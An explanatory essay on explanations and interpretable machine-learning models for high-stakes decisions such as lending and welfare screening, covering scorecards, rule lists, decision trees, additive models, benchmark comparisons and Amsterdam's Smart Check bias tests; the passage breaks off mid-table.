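Suppose an explanation shows that the model estimates the applicant's risk of default at 10% with her income of £30,000, but would estimate it at 8% if she earned £29,000. This looks backwards, because a higher income shouldn't make her a worse risk. If that is right, at least one estimate must be wrong, but it may be the 8%. For example, if the true risks are 10% at £30,000 and 11% at £29,000, the bank was right to refuse her.

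Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for three common methods: LIME, counterfactual explanations, and anchors, which are sets of facts that nearly always determine the decision for similar people. Even if the applicant's common sense is correct, a conflict with the explanation shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near her case, as most models do. Her common sense may also be wrong, since risk doesn't always fall as income rises.

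The argument is convincing for disputes about whether the bank estimated someone's risk correctly. It isn't meant to cover ethical objections, where an explanation can be more useful. An applicant who learns that the model counted her race against her doesn't have to prove that she would have repaid. Reasons can also reveal mistakes in the data. If someone who has always paid on time receives a notice that lists missed payments, she knows which part of her file to check.

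### Better evidence and what-if access

Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that should persuade a bank to reverse a decision by its own standards.

The simplest case is a mistake in the records. Suppose the applicant finds that the bank has recorded a debt belonging to someone else with the same name. She also has to show that the debt affected the decision, so they propose what-if access, which would let her run the model on a limited number of altered inputs. She could remove the debt and see whether the model approves her. If it does and she can prove that the debt isn't hers, the bank can defend its refusal only by doubting its own model. Glenn Rodriguez, the New York prisoner who disputed an answer on his COMPAS form, had no way to run this test.

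Disagreement between equally good models is another kind of evidence. Suppose the bank takes a random sample of 100 models that its training procedure could have produced, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 approve her. Either the 60 or the 40 are wrong, so a model drawn at random from the sample has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues want banks to tell applicants about such disagreement. Their argument fails if the bank has a good reason to prefer the model it chose. Even if all 100 models agreed, they could share the same mistake.

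The applicant may also have evidence that the model doesn't use. Perhaps she missed her payments because she was in hospital, and has since repaid everything. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using additional evidence can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the predictions make the best use of it. A bank has no formula for weighing a letter from a hospital, so a person would have to judge it. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that this often turns into a negotiation.

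What-if access resembles the Court of Justice's suggestion in CK's case, except that the applicant chooses which changes to test. That choice makes the access more useful to her and riskier for the bank. If the bank returned exact scores, she could copy a simple model or look for the fact that is easiest to fake. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge the threat to proprietary information. The bank could reduce both risks by returning only "approve" or "refuse" and accepting changes only to the facts she disputes. She could still test whether the stranger's debt affected the decision, but she couldn't explore the model freely.

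They argue that the GDPR may already give people a right to all this, because it allows them to express their point of view, which could include submitting new evidence, and because what-if access could count as a form of explanation. The Court of Justice suggested describing the effect of different data, but it didn't require a tool for testing different data or a report on disagreement between models.

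### Explanation or justification

Górski doubts that technical explanations are what a refused borrower needs. Górski argues that in practice these explanations give either too little information (a black-box system was involved) or too much (formulas and weights with no clear connection to the borrower's situation). The result is a "regulatory fiction", in which the lender complies with the law on paper but the borrower learns nothing useful.

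The alternative draws on an old philosophical distinction between how someone reached a conclusion and what justifies it. A judge may reach a verdict on a hunch, but the written judgment has to rest on the law and the evidence. Attribution methods describe how a model reached its output. Górski wants the legal right to an explanation to also include a justification based on legal, procedural and social norms.

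Two of Górski's sample explanations are that an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection, and that the lender would have approved the same person at 50 or younger. Both could be accurate, but neither explains why the lender may count age. Under Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive, lenders must use relevant and accurate information about a person's finances that is necessary and proportionate for the loan. A lender might argue that a ten-year loan would run into the applicant's retirement, when her income will fall, but this argument wouldn't apply to a one-year loan. The applicant could also answer it, perhaps with proof of a good pension.

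The best reply is that a justification can be sound and have nothing to do with the decision. The lender's lawyers could send the retirement argument to every older applicant, even if the model's decisions had depended on their postcodes instead. Zerilli and colleagues described the same problem in people, who often rationalise their decisions afterwards. The word "actually" in both the Court's ruling and the American rule on reasons guards against such justifications.

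Górski's proposal can survive this objection because, despite the paper's title, it adds a justification to the technical explanation rather than replacing it. But someone then has to check that the justification matches the explanation. An auditor could submit the same one-year loan application twice, with the applicant's age as 50 and then as 55. If the score falls, retirement can't be the whole reason the model counts age.

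## Building a model that people can read

If people could read the bank's model, they wouldn't need a separate explanation of it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should stop explaining black boxes used for high-stakes decisions and build interpretable models instead. Algorithms can now fit several kinds of readable model to data, but each kind suits only some tasks.

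### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, treats a post-hoc explanation as a second model that imitates the black box. The argument has three steps:

1. If the second model always matched the black box, the bank could make its decisions with the second model and wouldn't need the black box.
2. If the two sometimes differ, the explanation is wrong in those cases. An explanation that is right for 90% of applicants is wrong for one in ten, so no applicant can be sure of hers.
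3. For high-stakes decisions, the bank should therefore use an interpretable model wherever one predicts equally well.

Even if the bank runs both models on an applicant's file and gets the same answer, the models may have reached it for different reasons. ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depends on race even among people of the same age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not use race at all. A linear approximation could give weight to race merely because race is correlated with age and criminal history.

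The first two steps work best against explanations that imitate the whole model. They don't apply to a single true statement about the model, such as "with £1,000 less debt you would have got the loan". Rudin objects to these counterfactuals for a different reason. Any one of several changes would usually reverse a refusal, and the bank doesn't know whether the applicant would find it easier to save money or to get a better-paid job. With a readable model, the applicant could work out the options herself.

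Small models also give people fewer chances to make clerical errors. Someone has to enter more than 130 facts to calculate a COMPAS score. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 5% for a model with five inputs. A judge who can read the model can also see what it leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to weigh it separately, and Rudin suspects many of them don't know this.

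The third step depends on whether accurate, readable models exist. Rudin expects them for many tasks because different kinds of model often predict about equally well, which suggests a large Rashomon set. The larger and more varied that set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. This makes the search worthwhile but doesn't guarantee success on any particular task.

### When to allow a black box

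Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, organisations should not be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box in that situation could count as a form of false advertising. Under a weaker version of the rule, organisations could deploy black boxes but would have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. They would then have to try those methods, and critics could point out a half-hearted attempt.

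Rudin doubts that the market will produce readable models by itself. A company can't charge much for a model made of three rules that anyone can copy. It also has a reason to make a secret model complicated, because outsiders could easily reverse-engineer a simple one. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing the model. She also concedes that a mandate could drive companies away if lawmakers applied it too broadly.

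The rule leaves open how close two models must be to count as equal, and by which measure. It is also hard to enforce, because a bank that fails to find a good interpretable model hasn't shown that none exists. Some fitting algorithms help by proving that no better model of a given kind exists for the training data.

### What counts as interpretable

A law of this sort would need a test for "interpretable", and critics can object that the word has no agreed definition. Rudin accepts that it has no single definition but denies that this is a serious problem. As Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, accuracy has no single definition either. A bank can count wrong decisions, or measure how well its model ranks borrowers, and it chooses whatever suits the task. They treat interpretability the same way and write the general problem as

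minimise: average prediction loss + *C* × interpretability penalty,

subject to any fixed constraints. The penalty might be the number of variables, and a constraint might be that risk never falls as missed payments increase. For tables of meaningful facts, the usual choice is sparsity, meaning few terms, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Sparsity isn't always enough, and people may distrust a model that seems too simple for the subject. For loans, Rudin and colleagues suggest several small models, for example one for length of credit history and one for past defaults, with a larger model that combines their results.

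Letting each organisation choose its own definition of an interpretable model works well for someone designing a model but less well for a regulator, because a vendor can choose a definition that its product already meets. A regulator would have to set the test for each field in advance. For lending, the test might be whether a loan officer can calculate the score by hand from the applicant's file.

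### Scorecards

A scorecard gives whole-number points for a few yes/no facts, adds them up and converts the total into a risk. Ernest Burgess published one for parole decisions in 1928. Experts have often chosen the points themselves, as a panel did for CHADS₂, a score for stroke risk.

Newer algorithms choose both the facts and the points from data. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, fitted this scorecard to loan records from the credit-scoring company FICO:

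| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Last credit check less than a month ago, or date missing | 2 |
| Date of last credit check missing | −4 |
| 12 or fewer accounts in good standing | 2 |
| External risk estimate of 79 or less | 3 |
| External risk estimate of 70 or less | 3 more |

| Total | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 6.7% | 13.2% | 18.2% | 24.4% | 32.0% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 59.3% | 75.5% | 86.8% |

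Suppose an applicant has an external risk estimate of 74, nine accounts in good standing, and a last credit check four months ago. She gets 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 points, which corresponds to a risk of 50%. (The risks are high because about half the borrowers in this dataset had fallen badly behind on their payments.) With 13 good accounts instead of nine, she would have 3 points and a risk of 32%. With an external estimate of 68 instead of 74, she would have 8 points and a risk of 75.5%.

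A careful reader will also notice that an applicant with no date for her last credit check gets 2 − 4 = −2 points, which makes her look safer than someone whose last check was four months ago. That may be reasonable if a missing date usually means that she hasn't applied for credit lately. If it means that part of her file is lost, the scorecard has the same sort of fault as a program that reads a blank income as zero. The bank might never have noticed this problem in a network with thousands of weights.

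To fit a scorecard, Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, minimise

(1/*n*) Σ log(1 + exp(−*yᵢsᵢ*)) + *C* × (number of non-zero weights),

where *sᵢ* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*xᵢ*₁ + *w*₂*xᵢ*₂ + … is the total for borrower *i*, and each weight is a whole number in a small range, such as −5 to 5. The value of *yᵢ* is 1 if she defaulted and −1 if she repaid. The penalty doesn't count the starting value *w*₀.

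The first term is the prediction loss. For a borrower who defaulted, it is 0.11 if the scorecard gave her a 90% risk and 2.3 if it gave her a 10% risk, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. The second term adds *C* for each line of the scorecard. If *C* is 0.01, a sixth line is worth adding only if it lowers the average loss by more than 0.01.

The bank can add its own requirements, such as no more than three age thresholds or a limit on how far the model's decisions may differ between two groups. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) changes the algorithm's goal to finding the scorecard that leads to the most useful decisions.

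### Why whole numbers are hard to fit

Suppose the bank turns its forty facts into 400 yes/no variables, such as "income under £20,000" and "income under £25,000". There are about 83 billion ways to choose five of them. If each chosen variable can have any of ten non-zero weights, there are over 8 × 10¹⁵ possible scorecards, and a computer that tested a million per second would need more than 260 years to test them all. Finding the best scorecard is NP-hard in general.

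Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is an obvious shortcut to a scorecard, but it can discard useful information. Rudin and colleagues give an example with weights of 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30, 0.25 and many more small ones. Rounding leaves 5, 6 and a row of zeros, even though the small weights may have mattered a lot together.

Ustun and Rudin's program, RiskSLIM, approximates the curved loss from below with flat surfaces, which are easier to work with, and adds more surfaces where the fit is poor. It also divides the possible weights into regions and discards any region that can't contain the best scorecard. The surfaces give a lower limit on the loss plus penalty. If the best scorecard found so far reaches that limit, no other scorecard within the constraints can do better on the training data. In a test with 50,000 artificial records and 20 variables, a standard version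 of the method had found only a poor scorecard after six hours. RiskSLIM found a good one after nine minutes and the best one after 234 minutes.

If the bank has proof that its five-line scorecard is the best possible and the scorecard still predicts badly, a longer search won't help, and the bank has to allow more lines or loosen another constraint.

FasterRisk gives up the proof to save time. It works in three steps:

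1. Find the ten best models with one variable, try adding a second variable to each, keep the ten best results, and continue up to the chosen size.
2. Swap one variable at a time to collect other models that fit almost as well.
3. Multiply each model's weights by up to 20 different numbers before rounding them, and keep the version with the lowest loss.

Multiplying the weights before rounding preserves more of their original proportions. Weights of 1.45 and 0.87 both round to 1, but doubling them first gives 2.9 and 1.74, which round to 3 and 2. The risk table reverses the doubling, so the reader still sees only whole points. On the FICO records, RiskSLIM exceeded a 15-minute limit for every scorecard with more than one variable, while FasterRisk finished within minutes.

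*Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) builds scorecards by gradient boosting, the method behind Rotterdam's welfare model. On classification tasks, these scorecards needed 60% fewer rules on average than those from AutoScore, a regression-based method.

### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits a person decides the outcome. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, fitted one to records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict whether they would be arrested again within two years:

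1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin compares this list with COMPAS, and the two were about equally accurate on the county's data. The list predicts arrest for a 22-year-old with two priors but not for a 24-year-old with the same record. It also predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a woman of the same age and record. In *Loomis*, the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Anyone can see how this list uses gender, and a defendant's lawyer can argue that it shouldn't.

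Small changes in such a list can change the predictions for people near its cutoffs. In slides for a talk with the same title as the 2018 paper, Rudin gives the age bands as 19 to 20 and 21 to 22. An 18-year-old man with no record and a 23-year-old with two priors would both get a different prediction under those bands. A court would therefore need to know which version it was using.

The fitting program, CORELS, minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a fixed penalty for each rule. It avoids testing every list by ruling out bad beginnings. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per rule, and the best list so far has three rules and is wrong about 34% of people, for a total of 0.37. The program then tries a list whose first two rules are wrong about 36% of all the people in the data. Later rules can't correct those mistakes, so every list that begins this way has a total of at least 0.38, and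 the program discards them all. It also keeps only the best order when several beginnings contain the same rules.

Across several datasets, CORELS generally found the best list within seconds and proved that it was the best within about ten minutes. The proof applies only to the training data and to lists made from the conditions that the programmers supplied. Angelino and colleagues warn that their models are purely predictive. The list doesn't show that being 19 causes an arrest, or that longer sentences would prevent one.

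A long rule list is harder to read than its individual rules, because rule 20 applies only to people who didn't match the first 19. Unordered rules avoid this problem. Rudin describes a credit model that refuses anyone who meets at least one condition, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent accounts". The model might contain hundreds of conditions, but any one that a refused applicant meets is enough to explain her refusal, whatever else is in her file. To learn how to get the loan, though, she needs to see every condition she meets.

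### Sparse decision trees

A decision tree lets the next question depend on the previous answer, so it can treat tenants and owners differently. The usual fitting methods are greedy. They choose the question that best separates defaulters from the rest, do the same within each branch, and never revise an earlier question.

A greedy method fails when two questions are useful only together. In the example where moving house or changing jobs raised a borrower's risk but doing both did not, neither fact made any difference on average. The method would probably choose neither question, even though together they separate the groups perfectly.

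Greedy trees can also be larger than necessary. In an example from Rudin and colleagues, a greedy tree with 16 leaves got 69% of new cases right on a standard test problem. GOSDT, a program that searches for the tree that minimises prediction errors plus a penalty for each leaf, produced a tree with nine leaves that got 73% right.

The number of possible trees grows extremely quickly with depth. A tree with three questions on every path has seven questions in total, and there are about 127 billion ways to fill them in from forty yes/no variables. A fourth level raises this to more than 4 × 10²³. Programs that find the best tree rule out groups of trees that cannot contain it, much as CORELS does with rule lists, but they still struggle with deep trees or hundreds of variables.

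Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, found that most of the performance lost to greedy choices is lost near the top of the tree. Their program, SPLIT, searches thoroughly for the first few levels and assumes greedy choices below them. It can then replace the greedy lower parts with the best possible ones. SPLIT is over 100 times faster than programs that search the whole tree, with almost no loss in performance. The paper cites earlier work that found an average gap of one to two percentage points between greedy and optimal trees, and a gap as high as ten points on some datasets.

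An applicant can read a decision tree by following her own path, but an auditor has to look at every leaf. Babbar and colleagues measure simplicity by the number of leaves and cite a study in which people found trees with fewer leaves easier to interpret. Participants also preferred deep trees to shallow ones with the same number of leaves. In a deep, narrow tree, some applicants reach a leaf after only one or two questions.

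### Additive models

Yes/no questions are a crude way to treat income, because someone just under a threshold may get quite a different score from someone just over it. A generalised additive model gives each variable a curve instead. For the probability *p* of default, the formula is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *fₘ*(*xₘ*).

β₀ is a starting value, and each *f* is a curve that shows how much one variable adds or subtracts. The bank's curve for income might start at +0.8 for £10,000, fall to 0 at £25,000, and stay at −0.3 from £40,000 to £80,000. Above £100,000 it might rise again to +0.1, because some of these borrowers have irregular earnings.

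Suppose the starting value is −2.4, which alone gives a risk of 8%. An applicant earning £10,000 gets +0.8 from the income curve. If her missed payments add 0.4 and her other facts subtract 0.3, her total is −1.5, a risk of 18%. Unlike a Shapley share for a black box, the income curve also lets her see that earning £25,000 would lower her total by 0.8, whatever else is in her file.

An explainable boosting machine is an additive model that learns its curves with decision trees. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) and *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) describe the main steps:

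1. Start with the same prediction for everyone.
2. Fit a very small tree to the remaining errors, using only income, and add a fraction of its output to the income curve.
3. Do the same for the next variable and so on through all of them, then go round again many times.
4. Find the pairs of variables that interact most, and fit a joint effect for each pair.
5. Average the results of several runs on different samples of the data, and shift each curve so that its average is zero.

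The steps in each round are small, so the order of the variables hardly affects the result. The finished model may contain thousands of trees, as many as a forest that nobody can follow. But each tree in the main rounds uses only one variable, so all the trees for income, for example, add up to a single curve. In XGBoost, a common program for boosted trees, each tree can combine several variables (*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, 2025), so the sum doesn't separate into one curve per variable.

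People can read the joint effect of two variables as a heat map, a coloured grid with one variable on each axis. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) recommends this for insurance models. For two yes-or-no variables, such as moving house and changing jobs, the grid has only four squares. But forty variables form 780 pairs, so the model stays readable only if it includes just a few pairs. This kind of model can't include effects that depend on three or more variables.

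The curves can also be too flexible. If the income curve dips at £31,000, a reader can't tell from the picture whether those borrowers are really safer or a few of them just happened to repay. *BAM* (2026) therefore restricts each curve to a short formula. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) takes a similar precaution with scorecards by letting the user require that risk only rise or only fall as a variable increases.

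*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) points out that people can see exactly what an additive model does and still be unable to justify it. It proposes fitting the most accurate model first and then having experts remove or add effects, even if this makes the model less accurate. But experts can be wrong. A loan officer might remove the rise in predicted risk above £100,000 because they assume higher earners are safer, and the bank would then underestimate the risk of lending to people with irregular earnings.

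### Many variables, images and text

All four kinds of model become hard to read as they grow. Rotterdam's welfare model had 315 variables, so an additive version would have had 315 curves, and few people would study them all. Fitting also gets harder. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues put the practical limit for finding the best tree or scorecard at a few thousand records and tens of variables. Newer programs such as SPLIT and FasterRisk are much faster, but someone may still have to choose which variables and thresholds to try, and a bad choice can keep the program from finding a useful pattern.

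Images and text are a different problem because a single pixel or word usually means little. A model that recognised birds from five pixels would be sparse but uninformative. One solution is to measure meaningful features first. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) does this to identify a characteristic of storm clouds in satellite images, fitting an explainable boosting machine to a small number of features.

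Rudin describes another approach, a neural network that compares parts of a new image with parts of its training images. To classify a sparrow, it might match the head, throat and feathers with those of known clay-coloured sparrows, then add up the weighted similarities. People can see which parts the network matched, and these matches are the actual basis of the classification. But ordinary network layers still calculate the similarities, so a reader may not know whether two heads matched because of their shape, their colour or the lighting. Rudin and colleagues distinguish fully from partially interpretable models, and this network is best described as partially interpretable.

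A related method, concept whitening, trains a layer so that each of its directions corresponds to a named concept, such as "bed" or "airplane". These names can be misleading. According to Rudin's slides, an image lay mainly along the "bed" direction in the first layer of one network because it had warm colours.

### Proxies and borrowed scores

A readable model shows which variables it uses, but not whether they are proxies for others. An auditor who sees a postcode in a scorecard still has to check whether it is a proxy for race. The Florida rule list doesn't use race, but it does use prior offences, so it can reproduce any racial skew in arrest records.

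The choice of variables doesn't show what matters in the world either. Liu and colleagues produced twelve good scorecards for predicting whether customers would open a bank account after a marketing call. The first subtracted five points if an employment indicator was above 5,100. The second added five points if the employment variation rate was below −1. Their prediction losses were identical and their risk tables matched except for a shift of five points, so the two conditions apparently divided the customers identically. Nothing in the data favored either scorecard, and someone shown only one wouldn't know that the other existed.

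The inputs to a model can also be opaque. In the FICO scorecard, the external risk estimate accounts for six of the ten points an applicant can get, and it appears to be a score from another model. The bank could publish all five lines and the risk table, and the applicant still wouldn't know why her estimate was 74. The same problem arises if the bank uses a program to reduce two years of bank statements to a figure for "spending stability". To make the whole decision readable, the bank would have to use inputs people can check, such as missed payments, or get the other model's owner to disclose how it works.

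## What interpretable models cost in accuracy and how they fared in use

A bank that wants a model it can interpret may have to accept less accurate predictions. The loss is often tiny on tabular data about people, but it is large on some other kinds of data. An interpretable model can also treat people unfairly, as the city of Amsterdam found when it tried one on welfare applications.

### Why many good models often include a simple one

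In a 2001 article, the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that accurate prediction generally requires complex models. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. He also introduced the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many equally good models. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that this effect conflicts with his claim about complexity, because a large set of equally good models probably contains some simple ones.

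Suppose the bank's most accurate model has an income curve with dozens of small bends, and that any such curve can be replaced by one made of five straight pieces that never differs from it by more than one percentage point of risk. The Rashomon set must then include a five-piece curve if every model within one point of the best is accurate enough for the bank, but it may include none if only models within a tenth of a point are accurate enough.

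The set of models that fit the data about equally well is larger when outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with identical records can have different outcomes. Suppose 400 past borrowers share the same forty facts and each had a 10% chance of default. About 40 of them will default, but by chance the number could be 28 or 52, which is 7% or 13%. The bank can't tell from these records whether the right estimate is 7%, 10% or 13%, so models that give different estimates in this range fit about equally well. If the forty facts determined the outcome, all 400 would have defaulted or all would have repaid, and the data would rule out most of those models.

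Semenova and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe how noise leads to simpler models in practice:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample of records to the next.
2. A very flexible model then fits the accidents of its own sample and does worse on new people.
3. The analyst notices this in tests and switches to a simpler type of model.
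4. Among models of the simpler type, a larger fraction are about as good as the best one, which leaves room for an even simpler model.

Rudin had seen this happen in New York, in a project begun in 2007 to predict manhole fires and explosions. The data included notes typed by dispatchers and records of underground electrical equipment going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But the power company's engineers could understand the regression model, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the question, which made the predictions more accurate.

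### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on noise, and some tasks have very little. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so a network that recognises chairs can keep improving as it grows. Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate image and language tasks for this reason. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which a complicated function determines every outcome exactly. There may then be no simple model that approximates the function well.

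Simple models must also be flexible enough to come close to complex ones in accuracy. A linear score can only make risk rise or fall steadily with age, but the risk of reoffending falls and then levels off. An additive model can follow that curve. Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy because he compared complex models only with linear ones and with trees from CART, a greedy program from 1984 that could miss an accurate small tree even if one existed.

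A model that is simple in the mathematical sense used here can still have too many curves for anyone to read. The amount of noise also depends on what the bank records. A borrower's job loss is unpredictable from forty facts, but two years of bank statements might give some warning of it, and a complex model might make better use of the statements. So the bank still has to measure how well a simple model predicts.

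### Results on 51 datasets

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 51 real datasets chosen by hand from 1,053. It compared 16 kinds of model, including the explainable boosting machine (EBM), the additive model that learns its curves from small trees. The others included LightGBM and other programs for boosted trees, several neural networks, and pretrained tabular models. A pretrained tabular model is a large neural network that has already learned from many other tables. Given the bank's past records and a new applicant's, it predicts her outcome without first training on the bank's data.

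TabArena rates models by how often they beat each other, as in chess. LightGBM scored 1,532, the EBM 1,292 and a linear model 919. These ratings imply that LightGBM would beat the EBM on about 80% of datasets, and that the EBM would beat the linear model on about 90%. A win counts the same whatever its margin, so Erickson and colleagues also calculated how much lower the best model's error was on each dataset. On average, it was 8% lower than LightGBM's, 14% lower than the EBM's and 31% lower than the linear model's.

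Results vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. For yes/no outcomes, TabArena measures performance by AUC. For a bank predicting loan defaults, AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Task | Linear | EBM | LightGBM | Best pretrained model |
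|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit (150,000 borrowers) | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.866 |
| Credit card default (30,000 customers) | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| FICO home-equity loans (10,459 borrowers) | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| German credit (1,000 borrowers) | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.792 |
| Bankruptcy of Polish companies (5,910) | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.957 | 0.981 |
| Whether drivers accept a coupon (12,684 offers) | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.845 | 0.846 |

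On the four consumer-credit datasets, the EBM scored within 0.01 of the best model in the table. On the Polish companies dataset, it scored higher than LightGBM but lower than the best pretrained model, and on the coupon dataset it scored well below both.

Other datasets ask for a quantity instead of a yes or no. The figures for these are typical errors, so lower is better.

| Task | Linear | EBM | LightGBM | Best pretrained model |
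|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical insurance costs | 6,085 | 4,499 | 4,512 | 4,508 |
| Strength of concrete | 8.15 | 4.37 | 4.21 | 4.12 |
| Noise from a wing section | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Structure of proteins | 5.14 | 4.23 | 3.38 | 2.91 |

The EBM was slightly more accurate on insurance costs, but its error on wing noise was 80% higher than the best pretrained model's. This mostly fits Rudin's theory, since physical measurements usually involve less randomness than a person's health or finances.

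The coupon data fit this pattern less well, because people's choices are noisy too. The gap probably arises because accepting a coupon depends on several circumstances at once, while an EBM combines at most two variables at a time. On a dataset of phishing websites, the EBM did no better than a linear model, although LightGBM's loss was almost a third lower. A bank that suspects important interactions in its data should therefore test for them before assuming an additive model is good enough.

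An EBM that a bank published might do a little worse than these figures suggest. TabArena trains most models eight times on different parts of the data and averages their predictions, then combines versions with different settings. It chooses those settings for accuracy, without limiting how much a person would have to read. The results also date from mid-2025, and pretrained models may have increased their lead since then.

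A more serious limitation is that TabArena splits its data at random, so the test cases resemble the training cases. Next year's applicants may differ from last year's, but the benchmark leaves out datasets where such changes matter.

### How many more wrong decisions?

On the credit card data, the best pretrained model's AUC was 0.788 and the EBM's was 0.784. To see how this gap affects decisions, suppose 10,000 people apply to the bank, 1,200 of them would default, and the bank refuses the 2,000 with the highest scores. If the scores of defaulters and reliable borrowers follow two bell curves of equal width, the AUC determines how many of the refused applicants would have defaulted.

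| Model | Defaulters refused | Reliable borrowers refused | Defaulters accepted | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 574 | 1,426 | 626 | 2,052 |
| EBM | 644 | 1,356 | 556 | 1,912 |
| Best pretrained model | 652 | 1,348 | 548 | 1,896 |

With the EBM, the bank makes 16 more wrong decisions per 10,000 applicants than with the pretrained model, refusing eight more reliable borrowers and accepting eight more defaulters. It makes 140 fewer than with the linear model. A gap as wide as the one for the coupons would mean about 160 extra wrong decisions, which is much harder to justify.

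The 16 people matter, and a bank with a million applicants would have 1,600 of them. But one fault in the data, such as a blank income that the program reads as zero, could easily affect more applicants. If a readable model helps staff find such a fault, it may make fewer mistakes overall than the black box that scored higher on the benchmark.

### Do people make better decisions with a clear model?

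That benefit depends on people noticing faults. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether they do, in experiments with 3,800 participants. In the main task, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either its weights and predictions or only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in people's answers came from what they could see of the model.

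Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its prediction for a new apartment, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely than other participants did.

Surprisingly, participants who could see the model's weights were worse at correcting its large mistakes than those who couldn't. For example, a person can see that an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms is odd and that the model's price for it is too high. The researchers' tentative explanation is that the weights overloaded participants with information, so they paid less attention to the apartment itself.

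The participants in these experiments were members of the public pricing apartments, and a loan officer who used the same model every day might learn to do better. The experiments also tested a readable model only as a display for someone deciding a case, not as something an auditor could spend a week checking for errors before launch. The bank might do well to give the auditor every curve and show the loan officer mainly what is unusual about the applicant's file.

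In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Andrew Bell and colleagues similarly found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability when they compared models on two real public-policy tasks. They measured explainability by asking people to anticipate a model's output and name its most important feature, and also asked how well people felt they understood the model. But people could understand black-box models, with explanations, about as well as interpretable ones. One possible reason they gave was that extra information about a model can confuse people.

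### Amsterdam builds Smart Check

Amsterdam chose an interpretable model for a decision with higher stakes. A caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. It was supposed to send fewer people to investigators, find a higher share of real problems, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

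The city used an explainable boosting machine (EBM) so that people could see how the model reached its scores. It used 15 variables, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and it flagged anyone with a score above 0.56.

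In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and advocates. The council's comments persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but the council still opposed the project. In March 2022 it wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate, but the city went ahead with the project.

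### The bias tests and the correction

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators checked the people it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later had the city run further tests on its own data and return only the totals, because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records. The results for the first model depended on how one measured fairness:

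| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

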